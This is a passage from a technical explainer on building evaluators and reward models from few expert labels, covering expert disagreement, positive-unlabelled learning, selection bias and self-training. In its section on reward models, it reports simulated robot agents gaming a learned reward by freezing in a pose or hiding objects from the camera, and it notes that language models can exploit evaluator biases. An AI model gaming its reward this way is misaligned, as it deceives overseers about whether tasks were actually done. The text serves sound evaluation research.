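If every remaining case was equally likely to be chosen, the weight is 1. In a large archive, a case that was ten times as likely to be chosen as under random sampling counts for about a tenth. The mean of the weighted results is then correct on average, as long as every unlabelled case has some chance of selection at each draw. If the company labels only the transcripts nearest 50%, weighting cannot correct for the transcripts it leaves out. To avoid this, Farquhar and colleagues suggest sometimes picking a transcript at random instead, with a small fixed probability.

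The weights also add variance, according to *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022). In the table, 60 labels represent 160,000 transcripts, and the standard error of the 70% estimate is about 4.6 percentage points. A plain random sample of 200 would give 3.2. Better-chosen probabilities can reduce the variance instead, but probabilities that suit training may not suit estimation.

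The correction is sometimes unnecessary for training. Farquhar and colleagues found that it helped simple models such as linear regression, but could be ineffective or even harmful for neural networks, where each case mainly affects predictions for similar cases. The company might train on its chosen labels without weights but still need weights to estimate how often the assistant succeeds. Their guarantee also assumes that the evaluator did not learn from the labels used to measure its error, so the company needs separate labels for testing.

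### How much 16 labels can add

A study of search engines shows how much the choice of cases can matter. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026) had a language model write short Python programs that grade how relevant a passage is to a search query. The model wrote three programs for each query, based mostly on word patterns and the official grading guidelines, and the final grade was the average of their grades, rounded down. In one variant, they also gave the model a few passages that trained human assessors had already graded for that query.

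The study measured agreement with the assessors by Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}},$$

where $D$ is the amount of disagreement. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. The grades ran from 0 to 3 in the two collections used for development and in the one used as a pilot.

| Labels shown for each query | Development, 2019 | Development, 2020 | Pilot, 2021 |
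|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.613 | 0.483 | 0.653 |
| Top 3 by keyword match | 0.612 | 0.514 | 0.663 |
| 4, one per grade | 0.694 | 0.587 | 0.708 |
| 16, four per grade | 0.756 | 0.649 | 0.750 |

Sixteen labels raised alpha by 0.096 to 0.166, and more than half of that gain came from the first four. A likely reason is that the guidelines don't define the exact boundaries between grades, and one example of each grade shows roughly where the assessors drew them. Three labels for the passages that best matched the query's keywords made almost no difference. The gain was smaller on Robust04, a test collection of long documents in which relevant ones are rare, where 16 labels raised alpha only from 0.392 to 0.424.

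More labels could even make the results worse. In another test, the model received 64 labelled passages per query, but on average fewer than five of them were relevant. The resulting programs marked about a quarter of the test passages as relevant, whereas the assessors had marked half. Alpha was between 0.33 and 0.38, compared with 0.50 without labels.

A balanced set can mislead in the opposite direction. On Robust04, only 3.5% of the test documents were relevant, but on average 9 of the 16 labelled ones were. A small classifier trained on those labels marked far too many documents as relevant and reached an alpha of 0.131. When the researchers moved its thresholds to match the true share of each grade, alpha rose to 0.385. Labels that cover every grade help show where one grade ends and the next begins, but the evaluator also needs a separate estimate of how common each grade is.

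Agichtein and colleagues acknowledge that they could balance the labels only because assessors had already graded the passages. Their study therefore shows how useful a few well-chosen labels are, but not how to find them with little expert effort. The support company has no existing grades, so if 30% of its conversations are unsolved, experts would have to read about 333 random transcripts to find 100 unsolved ones. The company could instead sample equal numbers of conversations that a first evaluator scored high, middle and low, but any polite failures would be among the high-scoring ones.

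### How far experts agree

So far we have assumed that experts give one answer to each case. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented mental-health messages on eight factors. They had similar training and a shared scoring guide, but their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation (ICC), was between 0.087 and 0.295. The ICC is roughly the share of variation in the ratings that comes from differences between the cases, so most of the variation here had other sources.

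Some raters were consistently stricter than others, with average gaps of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, so random carelessness does not explain the disagreement well. They disagreed most about responses on suicide and self-harm. Interviews showed three approaches among the raters, who prioritised safety, prioritised keeping the person engaged, or gave more weight to culture. An average of such ratings may describe a response that fits none of the three approaches.

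Results from other fields vary. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), clinicians who rated diabetes advice had single-rater ICCs between 0.087 and 0.324 across the quality dimensions. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) reports ICCs of 0.748 to 0.940 for the average of five experts' ratings. The usual conversion gives about 0.37 to 0.76 for a single expert, which is still higher than in the other two studies. The cases may explain part of such differences, because the ICC falls when all the responses are about equally good, even if the raters are just as careful.

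For the support company, an expert's strictness becomes a competing feature if it correlates with something in the transcripts. In the earlier example, experts passed 28 of 70 billing transcripts and 112 of the 130 others. If one strict expert had read all the billing transcripts, the company could not tell whether the assistant handles billing badly or that expert passes fewer transcripts. Assigning transcripts to experts at random prevents this. Having two experts read some of the same transcripts shows how often they disagree, but they then cover fewer transcripts in total.

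### Disagreement among experts and ignorance of the judge

A judge can give two transcripts the same 50% chance of expert approval for different reasons. In one, the experts may be evenly split over whether to accept a temporary workaround, so 50% is the correct prediction. In the other, the experts may all agree, but the judge has too little information about the product to predict their verdict. Expert labels can improve only the second prediction, because the experts would still disagree about the workaround.

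Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, proposes a way to tell these situations apart. Lail works for Composo AI, an evaluation vendor, which has a commercial interest in such methods. The judge first predicts what share of the experts would give each verdict, written $\hat{q}$. The method counts this prediction as $k$ imaginary labels and adds the tally $c$ of the $n$ real ones:

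$$\alpha = k\,\hat{q} + c, \qquad m = \frac{\alpha}{k+n}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is a list of counts, not Krippendorff's measure, and $m$ is the updated estimate of the shares. A regression on existing labels sets $k$ for each case, using features such as how closely the case resembles labelled ones. If $p$ stands for the true shares among the experts and $y$ for one further label, the total uncertainty, measured by the entropy $H$, splits into two parts:

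$$H(m) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[H(p)]}_{\text{disagreement}} + \underbrace{I(y;p)}_{\text{ignorance}}.$$

The ignorance term is the amount that one more label would be expected to reveal about $p$.

Suppose the judge predicts an even split on two transcripts, and each prediction counts as much as five expert labels. The first transcript has no expert labels, and the second has ten, split evenly. The estimate is 50% for both, so their total uncertainty is identical. But under this model, another label would reduce the expected squared error by about 0.014 for the first transcript and 0.002 for the second. A company that ranks cases by total uncertainty would give both the same priority.

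Lail tested the split on 500 imaginary three-sided dice with known biases. A language model read a description of each die and predicted how it would fall. The ignorance estimate had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the actual error and 0.08 with the true spread of outcomes. The disagreement estimate correlated at 0.45 with the spread and at −0.12 with the error. The model's stated confidence was useless as a guide, averaging 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information and 15 when it gave the answer almost exactly.

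The test on human disagreement used ChaosNLI, a set of 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 annotators. Lail revealed up to ten labels per pair and compared rules for choosing which 10% of pairs should get more labels. Choosing by ignorance removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 for total uncertainty and 8.3 for random choice. Choosing the pairs with the fewest labels removed 14.3, which is statistically indistinguishable from 15.0. Lail's planned main comparison, which used a related score, was inconclusive, so the advantage of ignorance over total uncertainty is an exploratory result.

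The simpler rule did as well because the regression gave the judge's predictions nearly the same value on every pair, about five labels, so the pairs differed mostly in how many labels they already had. But almost all of the support company's 200,000 transcripts have no labels, so choosing those with the fewest doesn't narrow them down. The company would depend on the method's estimates of where the judge is unreliable, and ChaosNLI hardly tested those estimates.

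### Errors that labellers share

Collecting more labels averages out experts' mistakes if those mistakes are independent and go in both directions, but it doesn't remove mistakes the experts share. For example, if one expert approves a repair that fails after the chat, a second expert reading the same transcript will probably approve it too.

Labellers may also share errors because of their state while they work. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that people who label under prolonged stress may come to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but present no data from raters. Their indirect evidence comes mainly from content moderation, where reports have documented distressing material, heavy workloads and little support for moderators.

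The arithmetic applies to any shared shift. If $p_0$ is the chance that labellers prefer a response under normal conditions, and a share $f$ of the labels comes from conditions that change this chance by $\delta$, the data show

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta.$$

With the illustrative values $f = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.15$, a 50% preference becomes 53%, no matter how many labels the developer collects. A Bradley-Terry reward model that fits this figure exactly scores the favoured response about 0.12 points higher. This difference is small for one pair, but a language model trained against the evaluator can exploit it wherever it occurs.

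Agreement among the labellers doesn't rule out a shared bias, because people who share a bias agree with each other. Testing the evaluator on held-out labels from the same people doesn't rule it out either, since an evaluator that has learned the bias will score well on them. The company can at least show transcripts in random order, so that experts don't label one topic mostly when they're tired, and record when each expert gave each verdict. It can also ask experts to judge some transcripts again weeks later without seeing their old verdicts, and have someone outside the team label a few. To catch repairs that failed later, it needs information from after the chat.

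### Criteria that change during grading

People's grading criteria can change as they grade. When Shankar and colleagues had nine practitioners grade outputs in 2024, five wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of failure, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two practitioners at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they decided it was enough for most of the entries to be proper nouns. One of the two mentioned twice that they had given a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades.

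The researchers called this "criteria drift". Here the experts' own judgement changes, whereas in the drift defined earlier the evaluator's scores move away from that judgement. The researchers doubted that more time would settle the criteria, since people were adapting them to the outputs they saw. However, the study was small, each person had at most 40 minutes, and the participants were developers working on a task that most of them had not chosen.

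The later paper *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* asks how far such changes in criteria are improvements and how far people are just fitting their criteria to the particular outputs they see. In *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024), some users of an evaluation tool made their criteria more precise as they graded, while others made them more general. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) accepts that criteria should come from examining outputs, but argues that this is not enough for scoring. People also have to compare outputs with different scores to find what separates them, and the resulting rules have to cover every case.

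For the support company, this is a reason to start with a practice round. One of the nine practitioners thought everyone should look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. The experts could read 20 varied transcripts, discuss the ones they disagree about and write down a rule for handovers before starting on the 200. They should also check why a criterion changed. Learning that some handovers solve the problem is a reason to revise the rule, but accepting incomplete repairs because the assistant produces so many of them lowers the standard to match the system being evaluated.

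### Whether experts' judgement is one fixed target

"The experts' judgement" becomes a fixed target only after the company has decided which experts count, which version of the instructions they follow, and how to combine their answers. Suppose two of three experts would pass every proper handover and the third would fail every one. Under majority vote, a proper handover counts as solved. If the company trains the evaluator on the share of experts who approve, the evaluator should score the handover 0.67. If it trains on the strictest expert's verdicts, the handover counts as a failure. Three evaluators, each trained under one of these rules, could reproduce their labels perfectly and would still produce different success rates for the same assistant.

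More labels would measure this split more precisely but wouldn't resolve it. The company can settle the handover question by policy, because it is entitled to define what its support service should achieve. The psychiatrists' disagreement is harder to settle by policy, since each approach reflects a considered view of good care. Jafari and colleagues recommend methods that preserve such disagreement instead of forcing a consensus. This could mean keeping each expert's labels separate and reporting the evaluator's agreement with each expert.

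A policy decision also changes what the existing labels mean. If handovers make up 15% of the archive, about 30 of 200 randomly drawn labels concern them, and a new rule could reverse many of those 30. If the experts recorded their reasons, the company can find the affected labels and revise only those. If it stored only "solved" or "unsolved", it will have to reread the transcripts to find out which labels still match its definition.

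## Treating unlabelled logs as negative examples

The simplest way to train on logs is to treat the transcripts that experts approved as good examples and all unlabelled ones as bad. The support company would train an ordinary classifier to tell its 140 approved transcripts from its 200,000 unlabelled ones. This method does not use the 60 transcripts that experts marked as unsolved.

If experts would approve 70% of the logs, about 140,000 of the examples treated as bad are good. The share varies widely between systems. In the benchmark for *PROVE* (2026), an automatic evaluator for robots that move around and handle objects, people judged 3,762 of 6,500 attempts to be successes, so treating every attempt as a negative example would mislabel 58% of them. Selvaraj, Uttini and Kuosmanen (2026) released 3,118 attempts at tabletop tasks by real robot arms in *Rollout then Recycle*. Of these, 73%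 were failures, so the same method would mislabel at most 27%.

### What the classifier learns

A classifier trained this way estimates the chance that a transcript has a label, which differs from the chance that it is good. Let $y=1$ mean that a transcript is good and $s=1$ that it is one of the approved examples. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, explain when the difference is harmless. If the approved examples are a completely random sample of all good transcripts, then

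$$\Pr(s=1\mid x) = c\,\Pr(y=1\mid x),$$

where $c$ is the share of good transcripts that have a label. For the support company, $c$ is about 140 in 140,000, or 0.001. Even a transcript that is certain to be good would score only 0.001, so with the usual threshold of 0.5 the classifier would fail everything. But it would still rank the transcripts correctly, and dividing every score by $c$ would turn the scores into the right probabilities.

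Under random selection, even 140,000 wrong labels need not distort the ranking. The company still needs to know $c$, or equivalently the class prior, to set a threshold.

### Recovering the bad cases from the logs

Positive-unlabelled learning uses the class prior during training. It treats the logs as a mixture of good and bad cases and estimates the evaluator's errors on the bad ones without identifying which cases are bad.

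Write $\pi$ for the class prior, $f$ for the evaluator and $\ell(f(x), y)$ for the loss when the correct verdict is $y$. The company would like to minimise the average loss over all conversations,

$$R = \pi\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}[\ell(f(x),1)] + (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}[\ell(f(x),0)].$$

The approved transcripts provide an estimate of the first term. The second term seems to require labelled bad cases, but the logs are a mixture of the two kinds:

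$$p(x) = \pi\,p_{\text{good}}(x) + (1-\pi)\,p_{\text{bad}}(x).$$

Subtracting the good part from the whole leaves the bad part, and the same holds for the average losses:

$$(1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}[\ell(f(x),0)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{logs}}[\ell(f(x),0)] - \pi\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}[\ell(f(x),0)].$$

We can estimate every term on the right-hand side from approved transcripts, logs and $\pi$. Suppose the evaluator passes 65% of the logs and 90% of the approved transcripts, and $\pi$ is 0.7. Then $0.7 \times 90\% = 63\%$ of the logs are good conversations that it passes, and the other 2% that make up the 65% must be bad ones. Since 30% of the logs are bad, the evaluator passes about 7% of the bad conversations.

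The subtraction can go wrong when the evaluator is a large neural network. Such a network can memorise the 140 approved transcripts and pass all of them while passing only half of the logs. The formula then gives $50\% - 70\% = -20\%$ for the share of bad conversations that it passes, which is impossible. Training would still reward the network for pushing this number further down. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, prevented this by not letting the estimate fall below zero:

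$$\hat{R} = \pi\,\hat{\mathbb{E}}_{\text{good}}[\ell(f(x),1)] + \max\Big\{0,\; \hat{\mathbb{E}}_{\text{logs}}[\ell(f(x),0)] - \pi\,\hat{\mathbb{E}}_{\text{good}}[\ell(f(x),0)]\Big\}.$$

Training uses small batches of cases. When the difference is negative for a batch, the algorithm takes a step that raises it.

Kiryo and colleagues trained a network to separate even from odd handwritten digits, using 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled ones. With the uncorrected formula, the estimated loss on the training data became negative. The loss on new digits started lower than that of a network trained on 100 even and 50 odd labelled digits, but ended higher. The non-negative version finished with the lowest loss of the three. In larger tests with 1,000 labelled positives, it beat training on labelled positives and negatives on three of four data sets and was comparable on the fourth, a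 collection of newsgroup posts. The researchers gave the competing method only about 250 to 560 labelled negatives, a number they chose so that the positive-unlabelled method could perform better.

### Where the class prior comes from

The estimate depends heavily on $\pi$. If the company in the earlier example wrongly set $\pi$ to 0.6, the formula would give $65\% - 54\% = 11\%$ as the share of logs that are bad conversations the evaluator passes. The evaluator would then appear to pass more than a quarter of bad conversations, when the correct figure is 7%. If $\pi$ were set to 0.75, the difference would be negative, and the non-negative estimator would put the share at zero.

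Approved transcripts and unlabelled logs don't by themselves determine $\pi$, the share of cases that are good. As Bekker and Davis point out, a lack of labels could mean that few cases are good or that experts labelled only a small share of the good ones. A developer can sometimes tell which by assuming that some recognisable group of cases is entirely good, because the labelled share of that group then equals $c$, the share of all good cases that are labelled. Otherwise, experts have to judge a random sample.

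Kiryo and colleagues tested their method with priors up to 20% too low or too high and found that underestimates did more harm than overestimates. On one set of photographs, the prior that was 20% too high gave the best result. They suggest that a higher prior reduces overfitting by making the limit at zero apply more often. The best prior for training may therefore differ from the true share of good cases.

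Wrong assumptions about this share still cause problems in robotics. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) tested an earlier method on data where at least half the demonstrations were suboptimal, although the method assumes that most are optimal. The method's discriminator, the classifier meant to recognise the better demonstrations, became less reliable because its training task no longer matched the difference between optimal and suboptimal behaviour. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) revises the same estimators for data in which one class is much more common than the other.

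### When experts label short transcripts more often

So far we have assumed that the approved transcripts are a random sample of the good ones. This holds if experts read 200 random transcripts and the company keeps those they approve. It probably doesn't hold if the company asks experts to find good examples, because they may prefer conversations that are quick to read. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, note that labelled examples are often easier to obtain or more obviously positive than the rest.

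Suppose that only 30% of the transcripts in a different archive are good. Half of the good transcripts are short and half are long, but 90% of the approved examples are short. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the classifier recognises all three groups in the table perfectly and that training gives the approved set and the logs equal total weight. The odds it assigns to a transcript having come from the approved set then equal the transcript's density ratio, which is its group's share of the approved set divided by that group's share of the logs.

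| Group | Share of logs | Share of approved set | Density ratio | Classifier's score | Score after prior correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good and short | 15% | 90% | 6 | 0.86 | 1.8 |
| Good and long | 15% | 10% | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.2 |
| Bad | 70% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The evaluator gives good long transcripts one-ninth the odds it gives good short ones, although experts would approve both. At a threshold of 0.5, it passes every good short transcript and fails every good long one, so it now measures a combination of quality and brevity.

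The last column applies the usual correction, which multiplies the density ratio by the class prior of 0.3. It should give 1 for both good groups, but it gives an impossible 1.8 for the short ones and 0.2 for the long ones. The ratio between them is still nine because the correction multiplies every score by the same number. Bekker and Davis write the distribution of labelled cases as

$$p_{\text{labelled}}(x) = \frac{e(x)}{c}\,p_{\text{good}}(x),$$

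where $e(x)$ is the chance that a good transcript with features $x$ gets a label and $c$ is the average of that chance over all good transcripts. Here $e(x)/c$ is 1.8 for short transcripts and 0.2 for long ones, and changing $\pi$ doesn't affect either value.

The non-negative estimator has the same problem because it subtracts approved transcripts from the logs as if they were a random sample of the good ones. For long transcripts it subtracts only 3% of the logs, although good ones make up 15%, so it counts the other 12% as bad. The ranking is also wrong, because a short transcript with only a 20% chance of being good would have a corrected score of 0.36 and rank above a long one that is certain to be good.

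Some selection effects do less damage than others. If the only effect is that experts label clearly good transcripts more often than borderline ones, the scores for borderline transcripts are too low, but the ranking stays correct. Length is more harmful because it changes how likely a transcript is to be labelled without changing its quality.

Testing the evaluator on held-out approved examples would not reveal that it fails all good long transcripts. It would still pass 90% of those examples, because 90% of them are short, but it would pass only half of the good transcripts in the logs.

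A similar effect can arise when robots learn by imitation. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) trains a robot on expert demonstrations and others of unknown quality. A discriminator estimates the probability $d$ that an action came from the expert set, and the robot imitates the action with weight $d/(1-d)$. These weights are the odds from the table, so the basic version of this rule would give good short transcripts a weight of 6 and good long ones a weight of 0.67. *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) argues that such weights make too little use of good demonstrations that differ from the expert's, and proposes weighting actions by how much they improve the expected outcome instead.

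### Correcting for the selection

If the company knew $e(x)$, it could weight each approved transcript by $1/e(x)$, much as it can reweight labels from a deliberately chosen sample. Bekker and colleagues proved that a version of this weighting gives the correct loss on average.

But the company can't learn $e(x)$ from approved transcripts and logs without further assumptions, because a group with few labels may contain few good cases, or experts may have overlooked it. Bekker and colleagues therefore assume that selection depends on only some of the features. If it depends only on length, for example, the approved short transcripts are a random sample of all good short ones, and the same is true of the long ones. The company could have experts judge a few dozen random transcripts from each group to estimate its class prior, and then correct the two groups separately. But if the approved examples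 also came mostly from one month or one product line, the classifier could still use that difference to tell them from the logs.

Other methods first look for logs that are safe to call bad, usually those least similar to any approved example. This assumes that good logs resemble the approved ones. In the archive above, a good long conversation might resemble none of the approved short ones, so such a method could select it as a reliable bad example.

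### Why discriminators fail as agents improve

In reinforcement learning, the unlabelled cases often come from the agent in training, so the share of good ones changes over time. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a discriminator to distinguish an expert's demonstrations from the agent's behaviour, and rewards the agent for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, explained why this can fail. At first the agent fails at nearly everything, so treating its behaviour as negative is roughly correct. As it improves, some of its attempts succeed in the same way as the expert's. The discriminator is still trained to separate the two sets and may rely on irrelevant differences such as lighting, in which case a competent agent can get low rewards whatever it does.

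Xu and Denil kept the discriminator but treated the agent's behaviour as unlabelled, using the non-negative estimator. They tested this on a simulated two-legged walker and on a simulated robot arm that had to lift a banana-shaped object or stack one cube on another. All the methods came close to expert performance on the walker. On lifting, ordinary GAIL failed from the start unless the researchers randomly distorted its training images. The positive-unlabelled version learned faster than GAIL with this change and reached near-expert performance. It also did much better on stacking, though it fell short of the best possible performance.

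They also tested the discriminators on expert demonstrations of the lifting task that were held out of training. As training went on, GAIL's discriminator classified fewer of the held-out demonstrations as successes, though it still classified the training demonstrations as successes. The positive-unlabelled discriminator continued to classify both sets as successes, and it classified more of the agent's attempts as successes as the agent improved.

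The same concern applies to language models. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains a critic to classify answers as an expert's or the model's, and rewards the model when the critic misclassifies its answer as an expert's. Even if the model's answers are correct, the critic can still earn reward by detecting differences in style. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids part of this problem by checking final answers. It adds the model's correct solutions to the positive examples, so only its wrong solutions and deliberately corrupted expert solutions count as negative.

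### Marking where the reward model is reliable

Xu and Denil also used positive-unlabelled learning for a different purpose. A reward model trained on a limited set of labelled states can give high scores to states unlike any it has seen, and an agent can learn to seek those out. They trained a second discriminator, $D$, to recognise states where the reward model is reliable. States with reward labels served as positive examples, and the agent's own experience was unlabelled. The agent received

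$$\hat{r}(s) = \begin{cases} r(s) & \text{if } D(s) > 0.5,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Without this filter, the walker held a walking pose without moving. In the lifting task, the agent dropped the object and moved its gripper out of the camera's view, and in the stacking task it blocked the camera's view of the objects. The reward model scored all three behaviours highly. With the filter, agents did about as well on lifting as agents trained on the true reward, and on stacking they reached the best possible performance. Taking the lowest score from several reward models did not prevent the problem. Performance on stacking also deteriorated after a promising start when the filter treated the agent's experience as negative.

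Similarity to the labelled cases is a poor measure of quality, but it could help the support company decide whether to trust a verdict. A low value of $D$ for a long transcript would mean that experts had judged few conversations like it. The conversation could still be good, so the company could send the transcript to an expert instead of scoring it zero.

The class prior was the weak point in both uses. Xu and Denil chose it by trial and error and kept it fixed during training, although the share of successes should rise as the agent improves. In the imitation experiments on lifting, a prior of 0.5 worked best. The discriminator classified everything as a failure when the prior was low and as a success when it was high. Xu and Denil could compare these settings because the simulator supplied the true reward, but a company with only logs would need expert labels to compare them.

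### Labelling episodes or steps

In *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020) studied how many labels a reward model needs when a robot learns entirely from recorded episodes. The tasks for a simulated arm were putting an object into a box, inserting an object, sliding an object and stacking a toy banana. Each task had about 8,000 recorded episodes, half of them available for training the reward model.

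The researchers compared two kinds of label. An episode label indicates that the arm succeeded at some point, and a step label indicates whether the task is solved at a given moment. In a support conversation, an episode label would mark the whole transcript as solved, while a step label would mark the message after which the problem was solved.

With episode labels, they tried four ways of assigning rewards:

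- SQIL gives every step of a labelled success a reward of 1 and every step of an unlabelled episode a reward of 0, without training a reward model.
- ORIL trains a reward model on those values, with corrections that include positive-unlabelled learning.
- TGR (time-guided reward) gives a reward of 1 only to the later part of a labelled success.
- TGR-i refines that model by self-training, with two models that label data for each other.

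With step labels, the sup-demo method trained only on the labelled episodes. The sup-and-flat method also used the unlabelled episodes and gave every step in them a reward of 0.

| Task | Episodes with episode labels | Episodes with step labels | Labelled episodes for choosing a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put into box | 181 | 28 | 89 |
| Insertion | 199 | 16 | 101 |
| Slide | 206 | 19 | 76 |
| Stack banana | 371 | 47 | 59 |

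Directly imitating the labelled successes earned the arm between a third and two thirds of its score with the true reward. SQIL did well on the box task but worse than imitation on insertion and sliding. ORIL clearly beat imitation overall. TGR-i was among the best episode-label methods on every task, and in several cases it came close to the true-reward score. Sup-and-flat also came close to the true-reward score with far fewer labelled episodes, while sup-demo sometimes did no better than imitation. The researchers concluded that step labels could help when only 20 to 50 successful demonstrations were available, but that 200 to 300 could make them unnecessary.

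Eight times as many step labels made little difference to sup-and-flat. They improved sup-demo substantially, but it still seldom did as well as sup-and-flat with the original number. In this setting, the unlabelled episodes helped more than many extra labels.

### Choosing among reward models

These label counts leave out the episodes used to choose between reward models. For every task, choosing a model took more labelled episodes than sup-and-flat needed for training.

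Konyushkova and colleagues first tried to choose a reward model by its accuracy and recall, which failed because so few steps show success. Successful episodes end 20 steps after the arm solves the task, and failed ones run for 400 steps. If one episode succeeds after 200 steps and another fails, only 20 of the 620 steps show success, so a reward model that never predicts success is 97% accurate. A model that always predicts success has perfect recall, because recall measures only the share of successful steps that the model identifies.

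The loss on held-out data was also misleading, because it used the same assumed labels as training and so penalised a reward model for correctly recognising success in an unlabelled episode. The researchers used precision (the share of reported successes that are real) and two measures that combine it with recall. These correlated with the arm's performance but didn't reliably identify the best reward model in advance.

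### Why a simulated arm is a favourable case

The support company can't expect similar results from so few labels. The simulator detected exactly when the arm had solved each task, so the labels contained no mistakes or disagreements. The researchers also drew the labelled successes at random from all successes, which ruled out the selection effect in the example with short and long transcripts.

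Treating unlabelled steps as failures also caused fewer errors than one might expect. In an unlabelled episode that succeeds after 200 steps, the assumed reward is wrong for about 9% of the steps. By contrast, each of the company's conversations has only one label, and that label is wrong if the company treats a solved conversation as bad.

The arm's learning algorithm also limited the effect of errors in the rewards, because it used the reward model to decide how strongly to imitate recorded actions. When the researchers replaced it with D4PG, an algorithm that depends more directly on the rewards, the arm failed completely with the learned reward, although D4PG had reached reasonable scores on two tasks with the true one. The arm's good performance therefore doesn't show that the reward model would be accurate enough for monitoring or release decisions.

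Later robotics work still uses time but has changed the labels. *Large Reward Models* (2026) treats later frames of successful recordings as closer to completion than earlier ones, so people don't have to label each frame. In support conversations, this rule would count a detour during a successful repair as progress. *ARM* (2026) found that rating progress from 0 to 1 in each frame tired people and produced inconsistent answers. Its labellers mark only whether the robot is progressing, regressing or standing still, and a model trained on their labels then labels more data.

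### The value of labelled failures

Some recent methods avoid guessing about unlabelled attempts. *Dream2Reward* (2026) learns only from successful demonstrations, by predicting how each step should change the scene if the task is going well. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) requires a final success or failure label for every attempt, and estimates the chance of eventual success from each earlier point.

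*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) proves in an idealised setting that a detector trained only on correct statements typically can't learn to recognise false ones, but that labelled false statements make the task possible. Positive-unlabelled learning has more information than such a detector because the unlabelled logs include failures, but it needs the class prior to separate them from the successes.

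The support company knows its class prior only because its experts judged 200 random transcripts, and this also produced 60 labelled failures. A result that Kiryo and colleagues cite allows a rough comparison between using those failures and using the logs. With $n_+$ labelled good cases, $n_-$ labelled bad ones and $N$ logs, the guarantee for positive-unlabelled learning is better, under certain conditions on the evaluator, when

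$$\frac{\pi}{\sqrt{n_+}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} < \frac{1-\pi}{\sqrt{n_-}}.$$

For the company, the left side is 0.061 and the right side is 0.039. By this measure, the 60 labelled failures are more useful than 200,000 logs treated as unlabelled. Even an unlimited number of logs would reduce the left side only to 0.059. The logs would be more useful if the company had fewer than 24 labelled failures. This measure compares worst-case guarantees, so it doesn't predict which evaluator would be more accurate.

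The company could also use labelled successes, labelled failures and unlabelled cases together. Xu and Denil derived a loss that combines them, but left testing it to future work.

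## Letting the evaluator label the logs itself

The company could train a first evaluator on its 200 expert labels and have it label the logs, instead of assuming that every unlabelled transcript is bad. It could then train a new evaluator on both the expert labels and these pseudo-labels. This method, called self-training, needs no class prior and also uses the 60 transcripts that experts marked as unsolved. But any mistakes the first evaluator makes become training data for the next one.

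### How a round works

Self-training repeats a short cycle:

1. Train an evaluator on the expert labels.
2. For each unlabelled transcript $\tilde{x}_j$, take the verdict that the evaluator finds more likely as the pseudo-label $\hat{y}_j$.
3. Keep the transcript only if the evaluator's probability for that verdict is at least a threshold $s$, such as 0.8.
4. Train again on the expert labels and the kept transcripts, then return to step 2.

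With $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the evaluator gives to verdict $y$, the training in step 4 minimises

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i) \;-\! \sum_{j\ \text{kept}} \log p_\theta(\hat{y}_j \mid \tilde{x}_j).$$

An evaluator can improve by learning from its own verdicts. Suppose the experts passed several conversations in which the customer wrote that the connection was back. The first evaluator will confidently pass unlabelled conversations with similar wording. Many of those might also mention that a light on the router turned green, which no labelled conversation did. After retraining, the evaluator can recognise a working repair from the green light alone. It can also learn to treat polite sign-offs as a sign of success in the same way, even though they don't show that the repair worked.

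The threshold matters because an evaluator could fit all of its own pseudo-labels without changing its decisions. He and colleagues give this as their reason for keeping only confident cases. Training on those cases pushes the evaluator's predictions for them further from 50%, and its predictions for similar transcripts tend to move the same way. The boundary between the verdicts then tends to settle where there are few transcripts. Self-training therefore relies on the low-density assumption and can go wrong on cases such as temporary workarounds.

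### Why confidence is not correctness

An evaluator that has learned only to detect polite sign-offs would give polite transcripts a 96% chance of being solved and the others 10%. These probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that they match how often experts pass such transcripts. But the evaluator is at least 90% confident about every transcript, so a confidence threshold of 0.8 would remove nothing. The company would keep all 200,000 pseudo-labels, and about 12,000 would be wrong if the archive resembles the labelled sample.

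In the new training set, courtesy would match the verdict in every unlabelled transcript, and only 12 expert labels would contradict that pattern. The next evaluator would be almost 100% confident, even though nobody had judged any more cases.

A high threshold also favours easy cases. In *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that the images a threshold discards lie mostly near the boundaries between classes. For the support company, those could be the handovers and workarounds where the evaluator most needs guidance.

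### Self-training a reward model

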